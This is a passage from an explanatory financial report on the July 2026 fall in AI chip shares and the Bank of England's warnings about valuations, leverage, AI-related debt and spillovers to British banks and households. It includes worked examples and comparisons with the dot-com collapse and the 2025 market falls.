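Earnings forecasts and price-earnings ratios often fall together because the same news affects both. In the simplest formula for valuing a share, the forward price-earnings ratio equals the fraction of profit the company pays out to shareholders, divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If a company pays out half its profit, investors require 8% a year and they expect growth of 6%, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25. If they come to expect growth of only 5%, the ratio drops to about 17, a fall of a third. A rise in the required return from 8%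 to 9% has the same effect, which is one reason higher bond yields can lower share prices.

Shares in slower-growing companies are less sensitive to changes in expected growth. If investors expect growth of 3%, the ratio is 10, and cutting that forecast by one percentage point lowers the ratio by only a sixth. The formula is too crude to price a real chipmaker, because no company can grow by 6% a year for ever, but it shows why a small cut in expected growth can greatly reduce the price of an expensive share.

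Nearly all of the July fall in AI shares seems to have come from a drop in price-earnings ratios. Samsung reported record earnings, and TSMC raised its forecasts. The investment firm Neuberger Berman's *CIO Weekly Perspectives* noted that such violent moves can happen without any change in the outlook for earnings, "driven by positioning and multiples, not fundamentals". Multiples are price-earnings ratios, and positioning means which shares investors hold and how much they have borrowed to hold them.

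If earnings forecasts for chip companies held steady in July, a 28% fall in their shares was equivalent to a drop in the ratio of price to forecast earnings from 25 to 18. If forecasts had also been cut by 20% and the ratio had still dropped to 18, the shares would have fallen by 42%.

That calculation probably overstates the danger somewhat. Investors often mark a share down before analysts cut their forecasts, so part of July's lower ratio may already have reflected doubts about earnings, and a later forecast cut would then have lowered prices less. Still, profits were good when shares fell in July, so that fall is a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

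### What would happen to the wider market

In July, gains in other sectors protected the S&P 500 from the fall in AI shares. From late June to 29 July, American healthcare shares rose by about 9% and financial shares by about 5%, according to Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026).

The table shows how much this matters if AI companies make up half of the index, as they did in June, and their shares fall by 36%, as in the example above.

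| What other shares do | Change in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Rise 5% | −15.5% |
| Stay the same | −18% |
| Fall 10% | −23% |

The same fall in AI shares produces a correction in the first two cases and a bear market in the last. Even if other shares rose, the index would lose several times as much as it did in July.

Only an unusual event would make the shares of all AI companies fall by 36% together. July's losses were concentrated in memory makers and other chip companies, and Nvidia's shares rose that month. The Bank was concerned that many AI companies rely on the same few customers and the same forecasts, so bad news about the hyperscalers' spending could affect all of them. July is weak evidence for that, because the hyperscalers kept to their spending plans.

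### Were shares still expensive in September?

The Bank's valuation argument is the most debatable part of its case. When the FPC met, the PHLX index was still about 14% below its record, and the S&P 500 was trading at just under 19 times expected earnings, its lowest ratio since 2023. On that measure, the market had become cheaper since the Bank called it stretched.

But the ratio depends on analysts' earnings forecasts, which the Bank doubted. If companies earned 20% less than forecast, investors would have been paying nearly 24 times actual earnings.

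Shares also looked less cheap when compared with bonds. A price-earnings ratio of 19 means companies were expected to earn about 5.3% of their share price over the following year. The ten-year American government bond yielded about 5.2% on the day of the meeting, so investors were getting almost nothing extra for the risk of holding shares. This comparison is harsher on shares than the Bank's preferred measure, the excess CAPE yield, because it ignores the tendency of profits to rise with inflation, which a normal bond's payments don't do. Even so, the fall in the price-earnings ratio since the spring may have been just a reasonable response to higher interest rates.

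The case for the forecasts was that AI companies were still growing quickly. Continuum Economics' *AI Equities* described the recent moves as a correction or consolidation and judged that growth in AI revenue was healthy enough to support several years of plans for cloud computing and chips. But it thought further corrections could follow from time to time and spread to the S&P 500, partly because free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its investments, was slowing. The research firm also thought earnings forecasts for companies outside AI were too optimistic when poorer American households were struggling.

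The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports Bailey's warning that the AI boom could set off wider market shocks if either profits or productivity fell short of expectations. The two are connected, because businesses will keep paying for AI only if it helps them produce more or spend less. Profits could still disappoint even if AI raised productivity a great deal, since competition might force companies to pass most of the benefit on to customers.

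Water supply could also limit how fast data centres were built. At the Treasury Committee hearing on 14 July, Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, said that data centres need a lot of water for cooling. He said one question was whether water infrastructure could support the pace of building that markets expected. A shortage would delay the revenue shareholders expected.

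The Bank only had to show that the forecasts might be wrong and that prices left little room for error. On that reading, the valuation premise still holds, though less strongly than in June.

### Had July already reduced the borrowing?

In June the FPC found what the Bank of England called "a substantial increase in the use of leverage in equity markets". Events in July in South Korea and at the hedge fund Situational Awareness showed how such borrowing can deepen a fall.

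The fall also removed some of the borrowing. Situational Awareness had sold most of its shares, Korean margin loans had fallen by 10% by mid-July, and American leveraged chip funds had shrunk by more than a third from their June peak. If prices had fallen again, some of the most exposed investors would already have been gone. The Bank's estimate that hedge funds' borrowing from prime brokers had grown by about 40% in a year also dates from before the worst of the selling.

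At the end of August Bailey evidently did not think that the July fall had solved the problem. He wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the world's financial system. In its press release on the letter, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said that he was concerned about the increased use of leverage in both bond and share markets. The leverage, it said, was interacting with high valuations, market concentration and optimism about AI "in a way that could amplify a future market correction".

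The risks were "interacting" because borrowing is more dangerous when shares are expensive and investments are concentrated in a few companies. If a fund has borrowed against expensive shares in a few AI companies, one piece of news can cut the value of everything it has pledged to its lender. One disappointing company would cause much less trouble for a fund that had borrowed against cheap shares in many industries. Less borrowing after July would have reduced this danger, but the market's dependence on a few companies had hardly changed.

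The Bank intends to consult in early 2027 on changes to the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital as a share of its total exposures. Financial News reports that the proposals could let British banks with large trading businesses increase their leverage by around 5%. The FPC judged that hedge funds might then borrow more through prime brokers, which would raise the risk of sharp falls in share prices and of losses for the brokers.

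FPC members weighed this differently. John Glen, a member of the Treasury Committee, quoted the Bank's statement that "most" FPC members thought the benefits outweighed the costs. Stephen Blyth, an external FPC member, said members had all wanted to fix an anomaly affecting large domestic banks. They disagreed over a small additional cut for some other institutions, which could lead to more lending into markets.

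Bailey told the hearing that he would rather deal with market leverage through market rules than bank rules, and that the Bank would do more work before finalising the changes. Blyth mentioned minimum haircuts as one possible market rule. A haircut is the difference between the value of the collateral and the loan made against it. With a 10% haircut, an investor who pledges bonds worth £100 can borrow £90. With no haircut, the investor can borrow the full £100, buy more bonds, pledge those and repeat, so there is no fixed limit on leverage.

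This debate is decent evidence that the FPC took leverage seriously as a cause of sharper falls. It also shows that in July the Bank was still deciding how to respond.

### The $450 billion of AI debt

Dina, citing the Bank, reports that by early September 2026 companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt since the start of the year, more than double the total for 2025. That is nearly $13 billion a week, about three times the 2025 pace. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be roughly $660 billion.

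The $450 billion measures issuance, or new borrowing over a period, although Oral (2026), in *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*, described it as the level that AI debt had reached. It differs from the total amount owed because companies still owed money from earlier years, and some of the new borrowing may have replaced old loans.

The Bank's November report gave a smaller figure, estimating that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That estimate covers a full year but only one group of borrowers and one kind of debt, so the difference between the two figures isn't meaningful.

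Debt makes a share price more sensitive to bad news because interest has to be paid whatever happens to revenue. Take two companies that each make $100 million before interest. One has no debt, and the other pays $40 million a year in interest. If business worsens and both make only $80 million, the profit left for shareholders, ignoring tax, changes like this:

| | No debt | $40 million of interest |
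|---|---|---|
| Profit before the fall | $100 million | $60 million |
| Profit after the fall | $80 million | $40 million |
| Change in profit | −20% | −33% |
| Change in share price if the ratio also falls 20% | −36% | −47% |

So AI companies' borrowing could directly make a correction sharper, because it increases the fall in earnings, which compounds with the fall in the price-earnings ratio.

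Borrowing also makes the industry depend on lenders' confidence. A company that pays for data centres out of its profits can keep building through a bad year if its managers want to, but one that relies on borrowing needs willing lenders, who may pull back just when its shares are falling. If they do, its suppliers lose orders.

However, the whole AI industry had borrowed less in eight months than the rise in Microsoft's market value in roughly a week at the start of August, which was about $700 billion. Hyperscalers can pay a lot of interest from the large profits of their other businesses. The danger is greater at companies such as CoreWeave, whose interest bill already far exceeded its operating profit. The risk depends heavily on how much each kind of company borrowed, which a worldwide total doesn't show.

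Debt would also grow rapidly if AI were succeeding. Railways and telephone networks needed heavy investment before they earned anything, and lenders presumably expect data centres to be profitable. The $450 billion supports the claim that a disappointment would do more damage than it would have in 2025, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

### Why several weaknesses might give way together

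Even before the July fall, the FPC was worried that several vulnerabilities could cause trouble at the same time. In March the Bank of England warned that damage to the world economy from the conflict in the Middle East had made this more likely. It listed government debt, the prices of risky assets, and risky lending, including private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks. In September the committee thought the likelihood had risen again.

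Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance of a crisis in AI shares and a 10% chance of one in government bonds. The chance of both in the same year is 1% if the two are unrelated, but 10% if the same shock would always cause both. The risk of a double crisis can therefore rise tenfold without either becoming more likely on its own.

The bond and share markets could affect each other in several ways. Higher bond yields tend to lower price-earnings ratios and make new AI debt more expensive. They also reduce the value of existing bonds, which many hedge funds have bought with borrowed money, and a fund that loses money on bonds may sell shares to raise cash. Alencar described the reverse, in which heavy losses on shares could force investors to act on their bond holdings, setting off a chain reaction.

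The FPC singled out the market for gilts, which are British government bonds. Hedge funds' leverage there was stable but elevated, according to Financial News, and the risk of a sharp adjustment remained.

Events in 2026 only partly supported the theory. The July fall stayed mostly within chip shares and the Korean market, and the S&P 500 recovered within days. In the second half of September, chip shares gained nearly 14% even though American bond yields rose to a 19-year high, which shows that higher yields do not automatically bring down AI shares.

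This may be because part of the rise in yields followed strong economic news, which is good for company profits and so partly offset the effect of higher yields on shares. If yields rose because investors doubted that governments could repay their debts, there would be no such offset. Higher yields might also hurt shares later, as companies replace cheap loans with expensive ones. The premise is therefore plausible, but it depends on the kind of shock, and the autumn rise in yields was fairly benign.

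### How Bailey's warnings changed from July to October

On 14 July Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked Bailey whether risks to financial stability had increased since January. He said they had, citing the conflict in the Middle East and the cyber risk from the most advanced AI models. He did not mention share prices, and he mentioned leverage in share markets only later, in his answer about the rules for banks.

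He also said that the conflict had made the structural problems the Bank had already identified more likely to cause damage, and had probably increased the damage they would do, though it had not directly increased the problems themselves. The same reasoning helps to explain the September judgement, since AI shares could be more dangerous in September than in June even if their prices had not risen.

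The letter to the G20 was more direct about markets. A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) dates it 28 August, three days before publication. The S&P 500 had returned to record highs by then, but Bailey still warned that markets remained vulnerable to "a potentially disorderly correction that could spread across borders", according to the summary on the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He was concerned that one large shock, or several together, "could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities".

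Bailey wrote the letter as chair of the FSB, so it was not an FPC decision. But its argument is nearly the same as the one in the FPC's September record, and he chairs both bodies.

On 1 October, the day after the FPC published the record, the BBC asked him about the risk of an AI bubble bursting. "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point," he replied, in remarks quoted by Dina. He said AI had great potential to strengthen growth but also brought substantial risks. The Bank was watching the money flowing into it "very carefully", he said. He expected "some shocks" to markets and said the Bank had to make sure the financial system could withstand them.

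Bailey's quoted answer was milder than the headlines. The News International put "severe market shocks" in its title, but he gave neither a size nor a date for the correction. Alencar similarly wrote that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, was "predicting" that share prices "could" fall because they did not reflect the risks in the world economy. This wording blurs the difference between a prediction and a possibility, as reports about central banks often do.

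### Possible does not mean likely

The Bank's warnings about AI shares did not include even a rough date or probability for a correction, so they were not forecasts of one. Expecting "some shocks" comes closest to a forecast, but it is a safe prediction because markets have shocks in most years.

This makes the judgement difficult to prove wrong. If the Bank privately put the chance of a fall much worse than July's at 20% a year, the chance of three years without one would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so three calm years would be little evidence of whether the Bank had been right. A crash the following month would also be little evidence, because it could happen whether the risk was 5% a year or 50%.

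In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. Chip shares fell sharply in July 2026, but even at their low they were well above their level at the start of the year, so the fall is weaker evidence that the Bank was right than it might appear.

The Bank has to decide whether banks and markets could survive a bad outcome, so a small chance of very large losses can matter more to it than a good chance of small ones. The FPC left the countercyclical capital buffer at 2% in September because it judged that British banks already had enough capital. That decision is consistent with a warning that a sharper correction was possible, but it is weak evidence of the committee's view of AI shares because the buffer covers banks' exposures in Britain.

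The Bank's judgement would weaken if AI companies began to cover their investment from their own earnings, if hedge funds borrowed less against shares, or if bond yields fell. In late September, yields were rising and AI companies were still borrowing to invest. The evidence on hedge funds was more mixed, because the July fall had forced some of the most heavily indebted investors to sell.

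## How could a larger fall reach British banks, companies and households?

A much larger fall in AI shares would hurt Britain mainly by making it more expensive for companies to raise money. In its July Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England estimated that a 45% fall in American shares, combined with a sharp rise in companies' borrowing costs, would lower British GDP by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought British banks could cope with a shock of that size. The damage could be much worse if government bond markets also seized up, which the Bank's scenario did not include.

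### The Bank's hypothetical fall

Bank staff built a scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had expected. The fall starts in the United States and lasts six quarters. Credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens persistently.

The Bank attributed about half of the damage to British output to credit spreads and about 36% to share prices. Applied to the total of 2.2 percentage points, those shares give:

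| Cause | Share of the effect | Effect on British GDP (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher credit spreads | about 50% | −1.1 |
| Lower share prices | about 36% | −0.8 |
| Everything else | about 14% | −0.3 |

This shock is far bigger than July's, when the S&P 500 lost about 3% in the second half of the month. It also extends beyond AI shares. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 in June, so if other shares held steady, AI shares would have to lose 90% to pull the index down by 45%. A 60% fall in AI shares and a 30% fall in the rest would have the same effect and is more plausible.

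The Bank of England concluded that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten Britain's financial stability directly. But American and British government bond markets kept working well in the scenario, and the Bank said the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. A faster fall of the same size would probably force more investors who have borrowed to sell, because they can adjust more easily over 18 months than over a few weeks.

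### Losses at hedge funds and the banks that lend to them

Margin calls reduce the risk to banks that lend to hedge funds. A bank loses money only if the fund can't repay and the shares the fund holds sell for less than it owes.

Suppose a bank has lent a fund £70 million against shares worth £100 million. The shares can fall by 30% before they are worth less than the loan. If they fall by 40% before the bank can sell them, the bank gets back £60 million and loses £10 million, unless the fund can repay the rest from other assets.

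A 30% margin would have easily covered the PHLX index's 11% drop over two days in July. It would be less safe for a loan secured on shares in one or two memory-chip makers, some of which lost half their value within a month. Hedge funds had concentrated their positions in chip shares, so several banks might also have to sell the same shares at once, at poor prices.

A bank that loses money this way has less capital to support its other lending, so a loss on chips could eventually affect a British company with no connection to AI. The loss would have to be large, because banks can usually cover small ones from their profits.

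### Sales of government bonds

A fund that needs cash quickly may sell its government bonds, because they are normally easy to sell. Many hedge funds buy these bonds with money borrowed in the repo market, where a borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. If lenders in that market become nervous, the funds may have to sell more bonds.

Heavy selling of bonds lowers their prices and raises their yields. For example, a bond that pays £4 a year for ever yields 4% when it costs £100, but 4.4% when it costs £90. Banks take government bond yields into account when they price mortgages and company loans, so higher yields can make borrowing more expensive even for people who own no shares or bonds.

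Hedge funds added to moves in bond yields in two recent cases. After war broke out in the Middle East in February, funds cutting their borrowing amplified the moves in gilt yields. The gilt market coped, partly because the repo market kept working and pension schemes' liability-driven investment funds, which often borrow to buy gilts, had become more resilient. In France, selling by hedge funds contributed to a rise in government bond yields, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November. The effect on gilts was limited.

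Both cases are evidence that leveraged funds can make a bond sell-off worse. But neither began with losses on shares, so they are weaker evidence that a fall in AI shares could cause a gilt sell-off. After a share crash, investors seeking safety could instead buy government bonds and push yields down.

A collapse in confidence in AI could also affect bonds without any forced selling. Investors expect AI to raise economic growth, and faster growth makes government debt easier to manage. For example, a government might have debt equal to its annual GDP, pay 4% interest on it, and balance its budget before interest payments. If the economy grows by 4% a year in cash terms, the debt stays the same size relative to GDP. If growth is only 3%, the ratio rises by about one percentage point a year.

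If investors lost faith in AI, they might demand higher yields from heavily indebted governments. But the boom in data-centre construction may be pushing up interest rates by increasing demand for capital, so a slump in construction would tend to lower them. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

### More expensive credit for companies

The FPC had good reason to worry about credit, even though few large British companies depend on AI, because investors tend to pull back from risky assets in general after heavy losses. They may charge more to lend to a British retailer or manufacturer whose business hasn't changed, or refuse to lend at all.

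An interest rate rise of 3.5 percentage points adds £350,000 a year to the cost of a £10 million loan. Companies with fixed-rate debt would not pay more until they had to refinance, so the damage would build up gradually. Some would cancel investments or stop hiring before then. Lower share prices would also make issuing new shares a less attractive way to raise money.

Companies are most exposed if they have a lot of debt or borrow in riskier markets, such as high-yield bonds and private credit. These markets depend heavily on the mood of investors abroad. In June credit spreads were low by historical standards, so they had plenty of room to rise.

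British companies' total debt was low by past standards, and the Bank of England thought only a severe shock would bring the pressure of debt payments back to near its previous peaks. By November the FPC was a little more worried, particularly about small and medium-sized businesses and heavy users of energy. But banks were still lending freely, and their gross lending to British households and businesses in the third quarter was 9% higher than a year earlier.

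### Losses on AI bonds and private loans

Lenders to AI companies can lose money even if nobody defaults. If investors start to demand a yield of 6% instead of 5% on a 15-year bond, its price falls by about 10%. An insurer that holds the bond until it matures still gets all its money back, but a fund that has to sell early does not.

At the start of 2026 the amount of AI debt outstanding was modest, and the FPC thought this had helped to contain the immediate risk. New borrowing was changing that quickly:

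| Market | Share of existing debt, end of 2025 | Share of new debt in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American investment-grade bonds (the five hyperscalers) | 3% | more than 15%, to early May |
| American high-yield bonds (AI companies) | 1% | 41%, excluding refinancing |

The two rows are not directly comparable because the first covers only hyperscalers, while the second covers AI companies more widely. But in both markets, AI's share of new debt was many times its share of existing debt, so potential losses were growing every month. By November, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers' bonds to make up about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide in 2026.

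Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings and would probably keep repaying their debts after a crash. Loans to weaker companies, or to separate legal entities set up to own data centres, are riskier. Much of this debt lasts more than ten years and has mainly paid for buildings and facilities, not the chips inside them. If a building can't support newer chips, it may lose tenants long before its owner has repaid the loan, and the lender's collateral may be worth little.

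It is uncertain how quickly AI chips will lose their value. Customers were still paying for older chips during the shortage, which suggests that AI equipment may last longer than pessimists expect. But demand for old chips is likely to be weakest after a crash, when lenders need to sell them.

British banks could lose money on AI debt that they don't own. They lend to private credit funds and other investors, and complicated financing can hide how much these borrowers depend on AI. Banks also pay outside investors to take on some of the losses from their loans, in deals known as significant risk transfers. In July, these deals covered about 4% of major British banks' loan books. If a bank also lends to the investor in such a deal, some of the risk can return to the banking system.

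The Bank was running an exercise with banks and investors to find out how they would react to a severe downturn in private markets, and how their reactions would affect one another. Such exercises are useful because firms may plan to sell the same assets or rely on the same source of credit without knowing each other's plans.

### Pensions and household wealth

Many British workers have pensions invested in funds that follow the world's stock markets. American shares make up roughly half of the world's listed shares by value, so a saver with £100,000 in such a fund might have £50,000 in American shares. A 45% fall in those shares would cost the saver £22,500, even if shares elsewhere held steady.

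If the dollar also fell by 10% against the pound, the American holding would be worth £24,750 and the saver's loss would grow to £25,250. British share indices contain few AI companies, but that gives little protection to people whose pensions are mostly invested abroad.

After a fall, someone about to retire might spend less or work longer. A 25-year-old has more time to recover and can buy shares at lower prices. Workers with defined-benefit pensions, which promise an income based on salary, would lose little directly, because the employer's scheme bears the investment risk.

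For many households, a job loss or a more expensive mortgage would hurt more than a smaller pension pot. The Bank of England said in November that repeated rises in interest rates and living costs had left some households less able to cope with another shock, though household finances were still strong overall.

### Weaker American spending and trade

American households would also feel poorer after a crash and would probably spend less, including on British goods and services. Companies would cut the spending on data centres that had been supporting growth in the United States and East Asia. Britain could lose investment too, since it has the largest pipeline of planned data centres in Europe.

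A weaker dollar makes British exports more expensive for Americans. It also makes oil and other goods priced in dollars cheaper in Britain, which would offset some of the harm to households.

Trade would probably matter much less than finance, since only about 0.3 percentage points of the fall in GDP in the Bank's estimate came from anything other than share prices and credit spreads. That estimate depends on the Bank's model, and separating trade from finance is somewhat artificial because a British exporter might lose American customers and find it harder to borrow at the same time, with each problem making the other worse.

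### Why the FPC thought British banks could cope

Profits are a bank's first protection against losses. British banks' underlying return on tangible equity was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Financial News. That is about £17 of profit a year for every £100 of shareholders' money, excluding goodwill and similar assets. Few of their borrowers were failing to repay. But profits can disappear quickly in a recession, and banks pay out much of what they earn in dividends and share buybacks, so they also need capital.

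The countercyclical capital buffer is the part of that capital requirement that the FPC can most readily reduce in a crisis. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in Britain, and must hold capital equal to 13% of them, including the 2% buffer. If it has exactly £13 billion of capital and loses £2 billion, it no longer meets the requirement. To get back to 13% without raising capital, it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by about £15 billion, which could mean much less lending.

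If the FPC cuts the buffer to zero, the requirement drops to 11%. The bank's remaining £11 billion then meets the requirement, so the bank can keep lending. The FPC did this after the Brexit referendum and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

Most banks hold more capital than the minimum, sometimes by several percentage points. This gives them extra protection, but it is also a sign that the buffers may not work as well as intended. Banks may be reluctant to let their capital ratios fall even when the rules allow it, because investors could see this as weakness. The FPC accepted that this was a problem and was looking for ways to make the buffers easier to use.

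Stress tests, in which the Bank of England estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession, are the strongest evidence that British banks could survive a larger fall. The Bank said that the economic damage in its AI scenario fell within the range of its 2024 and 2025 tests, and British banks had proved resilient in both. In November its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) said that in the 2025 test, banks focused on British lending had lost less capital, on average, than more international banks.

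The 2025 test is good evidence that banks could withstand the recession an AI crash might cause. It is weaker evidence that they could withstand a sudden breakdown in markets, where losses depend on who has lent to whom and how fast everyone tries to sell. It also came before much of the growth in hedge funds' borrowing and AI companies' debt.

In December 2025 the Bank of England was confident enough to cut its benchmark for the capital that the banking system needs from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%, the first such reduction since the 2008 crisis, the BBC reported. The Bank said in November that the changes proposed in its review, including those to the leverage rules, would lower requirements for major banks by about half a percentage point in normal times, or about £500 million for a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee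 wanted to free up money for lending but warned that going much further would put financial stability at risk.

### The planned changes to the leverage rules

Most capital rules let banks hold less capital against assets that look safer. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with nearly all its exposures, regardless of how risky they look. It is a backstop in case supposedly safe assets turn out to be risky, but it can also limit activities that otherwise need little capital, such as lending against good collateral.

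In July the FPC proposed changing each part of the requirement. The table shows the effect on a bank that lends only in Britain and has a buffer for systemic importance of 1% of risk-weighted assets.

| Part of the leverage requirement | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| General buffer | none | 0.25% |
| Systemic buffer | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0.70% | none |
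| Total | 4.30% | 3.75% |

The average effect would be smaller. After allowing for the capital that banks need to pass its stress test, the Bank of England estimated that large banks' required leverage ratio would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. If a bank with £10 billion of capital could operate at 3.8% instead of 4%, its maximum exposures would rise from £250 billion to about £263 billion. This increase of about 5% matches the FPC's estimate for banks with large trading businesses.

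One argument for the change is that the current leverage requirement is higher than the FPC intended. When the FPC raised the normal level of the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2% in 2019, the authorities reduced other risk-weighted requirements to compensate. They did not adjust the leverage rules, so those became tighter.

The countercyclical part of the leverage requirement also depends on how much a bank lends to households and businesses in each country, so it poorly reflects the risks of a bank that mostly trades bonds or lends to investors. Under the new rules, the FPC could raise the general buffer if risks grew, or cut it to zero in a crisis. Cutting it would give banks more room to keep trading when markets were under strain.

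The extra room could help banks support markets in a crisis, but banks could also use it to lend more to hedge funds, which is why the FPC thought the changes could raise the risk of sharp share falls. In September it said that banks' leverage would increase meaningfully if they used all of the extra room.

In June most members had expected a relatively small effect on leverage in financial markets, but some thought extra measures would probably be needed for certain firms important to British markets. At the July press conference, Ben Martin of The Times asked Bailey about criticism that the Bank might be creating the conditions for another crisis (Bank of England, *FSR press conference transcript*, 2026).

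One alternative is to restrict the borrowing directly. The Bank was preparing changes to the gilt repo market to reduce the risks from leveraged hedge funds, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. Such rules could make forced gilt sales less likely but would not directly limit what funds borrow against chip shares.

The benefit to the gilt market is also uncertain. *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* (Alexander, 2026) reported an industry panel's view that the market would need other support as government debt grows. Banks might use the extra capacity for more profitable business, possibly including lending to hedge funds. The Bank has yet to consult on the leverage changes, so it still has time to add safeguards.

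## How does July 2026 compare with earlier market falls?

The July 2026 fall looks much more like the two short falls of 2025 than like the dot-com collapse, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 78% and took 15 years to set a new record. This is only partly reassuring, because the dot-com collapse also began with a sharp fall and a strong recovery.

### Four falls on the same measures

The table uses the Nasdaq Composite for most rows because it covers nearly all Nasdaq-listed shares and existed throughout the period. It also includes the PHLX semiconductor index because chipmakers' shares fell the most in July 2026.

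| | Dot-com collapse | DeepSeek | Tariffs | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 10 March 2000 | 24 January 2025 | 16 December 2024 | 2 June 2026 |
| Low | 9 October 2002 | 27 January 2025 | 8 April 2025 | 29 July 2026 |
| Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | 78% | 3% | 24% | roughly 6–10% |
| Time from start to low | 31 months | one trading day | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Time from low back to starting level | 12½ years | under 3 weeks | 11 weeks | 8 weeks |
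| Fall in the PHLX chip index | more than 80% | 9% | about 40%, from July 2024 | 28–29% |
| CAPE ratio of the S&P 500 at the start | about 44 | 37–38 | 37–38 | probably just over 40 |
| Main role of debt | Telecoms companies' borrowing | Little | Hedge funds cutting leveraged positions | Hedge funds, Korean investors and leveraged ETFs |

Three of the falls start from a record close. The DeepSeek fall starts from the last close before the market reacted to the news, when the index was about 1% below its record. The figure for July 2026 is a range because the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.6% from 16 July alone, while the Nasdaq-100, which contains many of the same companies, lost about 10% from its record.

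The last CAPE figure is also an estimate. Edison Group's *AI’s bubble watch* put the ratio at 39.56 after the Bank's October 2025 warning, compared with 44 at the dot-com peak. The S&P 500 then rose about 10% between the Bank's December 2025 report and late June 2026. Ten-year average earnings change slowly, so the ratio probably rose a little.

The chip index fell further between July 2024 and April 2025 than it did in July 2026. It lost about 40% in the earlier fall, but over nine months, compared with five weeks for the 2026 fall.

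### The dot-com collapse

In the late 1990s investors bid up the shares of internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. The Nasdaq Composite then fell from a peak of 5,048.62 to 1,114.11, according to Fortune (2015), and did not close above that peak until 23 April 2015. The S&P 500 and the Dow fell less over the same period, by 44% and 27% respectively, as BenefitsPRO (2013) reported. The S&P 500 recovered within seven years, according to Kiplinger's *3 Lessons for Investors From the Tech Bubble*.

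The Star's *Happy aniversary Nasdaq looks different 15 years after its peak* (2015) gives the Nasdaq's price-earnings ratio as 189.7 in March 2000 and 20.75 in March 2015. The index was at nearly the same level on both dates, so earnings had grown about ninefold relative to the index. Although the internet had succeeded, people who bought at the peak had made almost nothing except dividends. This is the strongest lesson from 2000 for AI shares because it applies even if AI succeeds.

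Most internet start-ups had raised money by selling shares, so shareholders bore most of the losses. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to build networks, and several went bankrupt, including WorldCom and Global Crossing. The companies building AI data centres are more like these telecoms companies than the start-ups. Even so, the American recession that followed was mild. The Bank of England staff analysis *All chips in!* (2025) attributes the recession to falling business investment.

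### Two quick recoveries in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. The Bank of England analysis called the release a "natural event study", meaning that one identifiable piece of news reached the market at a known time. It compared chipmakers, electricity companies and uranium producers with the Dow, which had less exposure to AI. The July 2026 fall is harder to study this way because several causes overlapped.

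Within days of the fall, Microsoft and Meta stood by their plans to spend heavily on data centres. The Nasdaq Composite was back at its earlier level by 14 February, but Nvidia took until June to recover, so in that case too the wider market recovered well before the shares at the centre of the fall.

The tariff fall had little to do with AI. Share prices had been falling since February, and on 2 April President Trump announced much higher tariffs than investors had expected. Nearly half of the Nasdaq Composite's 24% loss came in the next four trading days. Hedge funds cut leveraged positions in shares and American government bonds, and bond yields rose when investors would normally have bought bonds for safety. On 9 April Trump paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and the Nasdaq rose 12.16%, its second-largest daily gain. The index set a new record on 27 June.

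### What the Bank compared with 2000

In its October 2025 record, the Bank of England's FPC compared American share valuations with the dot-com bubble on only one measure, the earnings yield implied by the CAPE ratio, which was close to its lowest in 25 years. The record is often summarised more broadly, as a warning that American shares were as expensive as in the bubble. The committee also found that the five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, a larger share than at any time in the previous 50 years, including 2000.

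The forward price-earnings ratio, at 25, and the compression of the equity risk premium were also high, but still below their dot-com levels.

Bond yields explain much of the difference between the CAPE measure and the risk premium. The CAPE ratio of 44 in early 2000 gives an earnings yield of 2.3%, close to the 2.5% given by the ratio of 39.56 in October 2025. But a ten-year American government bond yielded about 4% above inflation in early 2000, compared with less than 2% in October 2025, so shares were a much worse deal relative to bonds in 2000. By September 2026, a large rise in bond yields had removed part of that gap between the two dates.

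Officials disagreed about how to interpret this. Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* reported that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, also saw valuations heading towards those of the internet boom. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cautioned against assuming that all bubbles are financial and said, "I don't see many signs that that's the case."

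Whether chip shares were in a bubble in the spring of 2026 depends on the definition. They probably were if a bubble is a rapid rise driven partly by the hope of reselling at a higher price. If the word means prices far above what future profits could justify, nobody can be certain until those profits are known.

### Real profits, partly from within the industry

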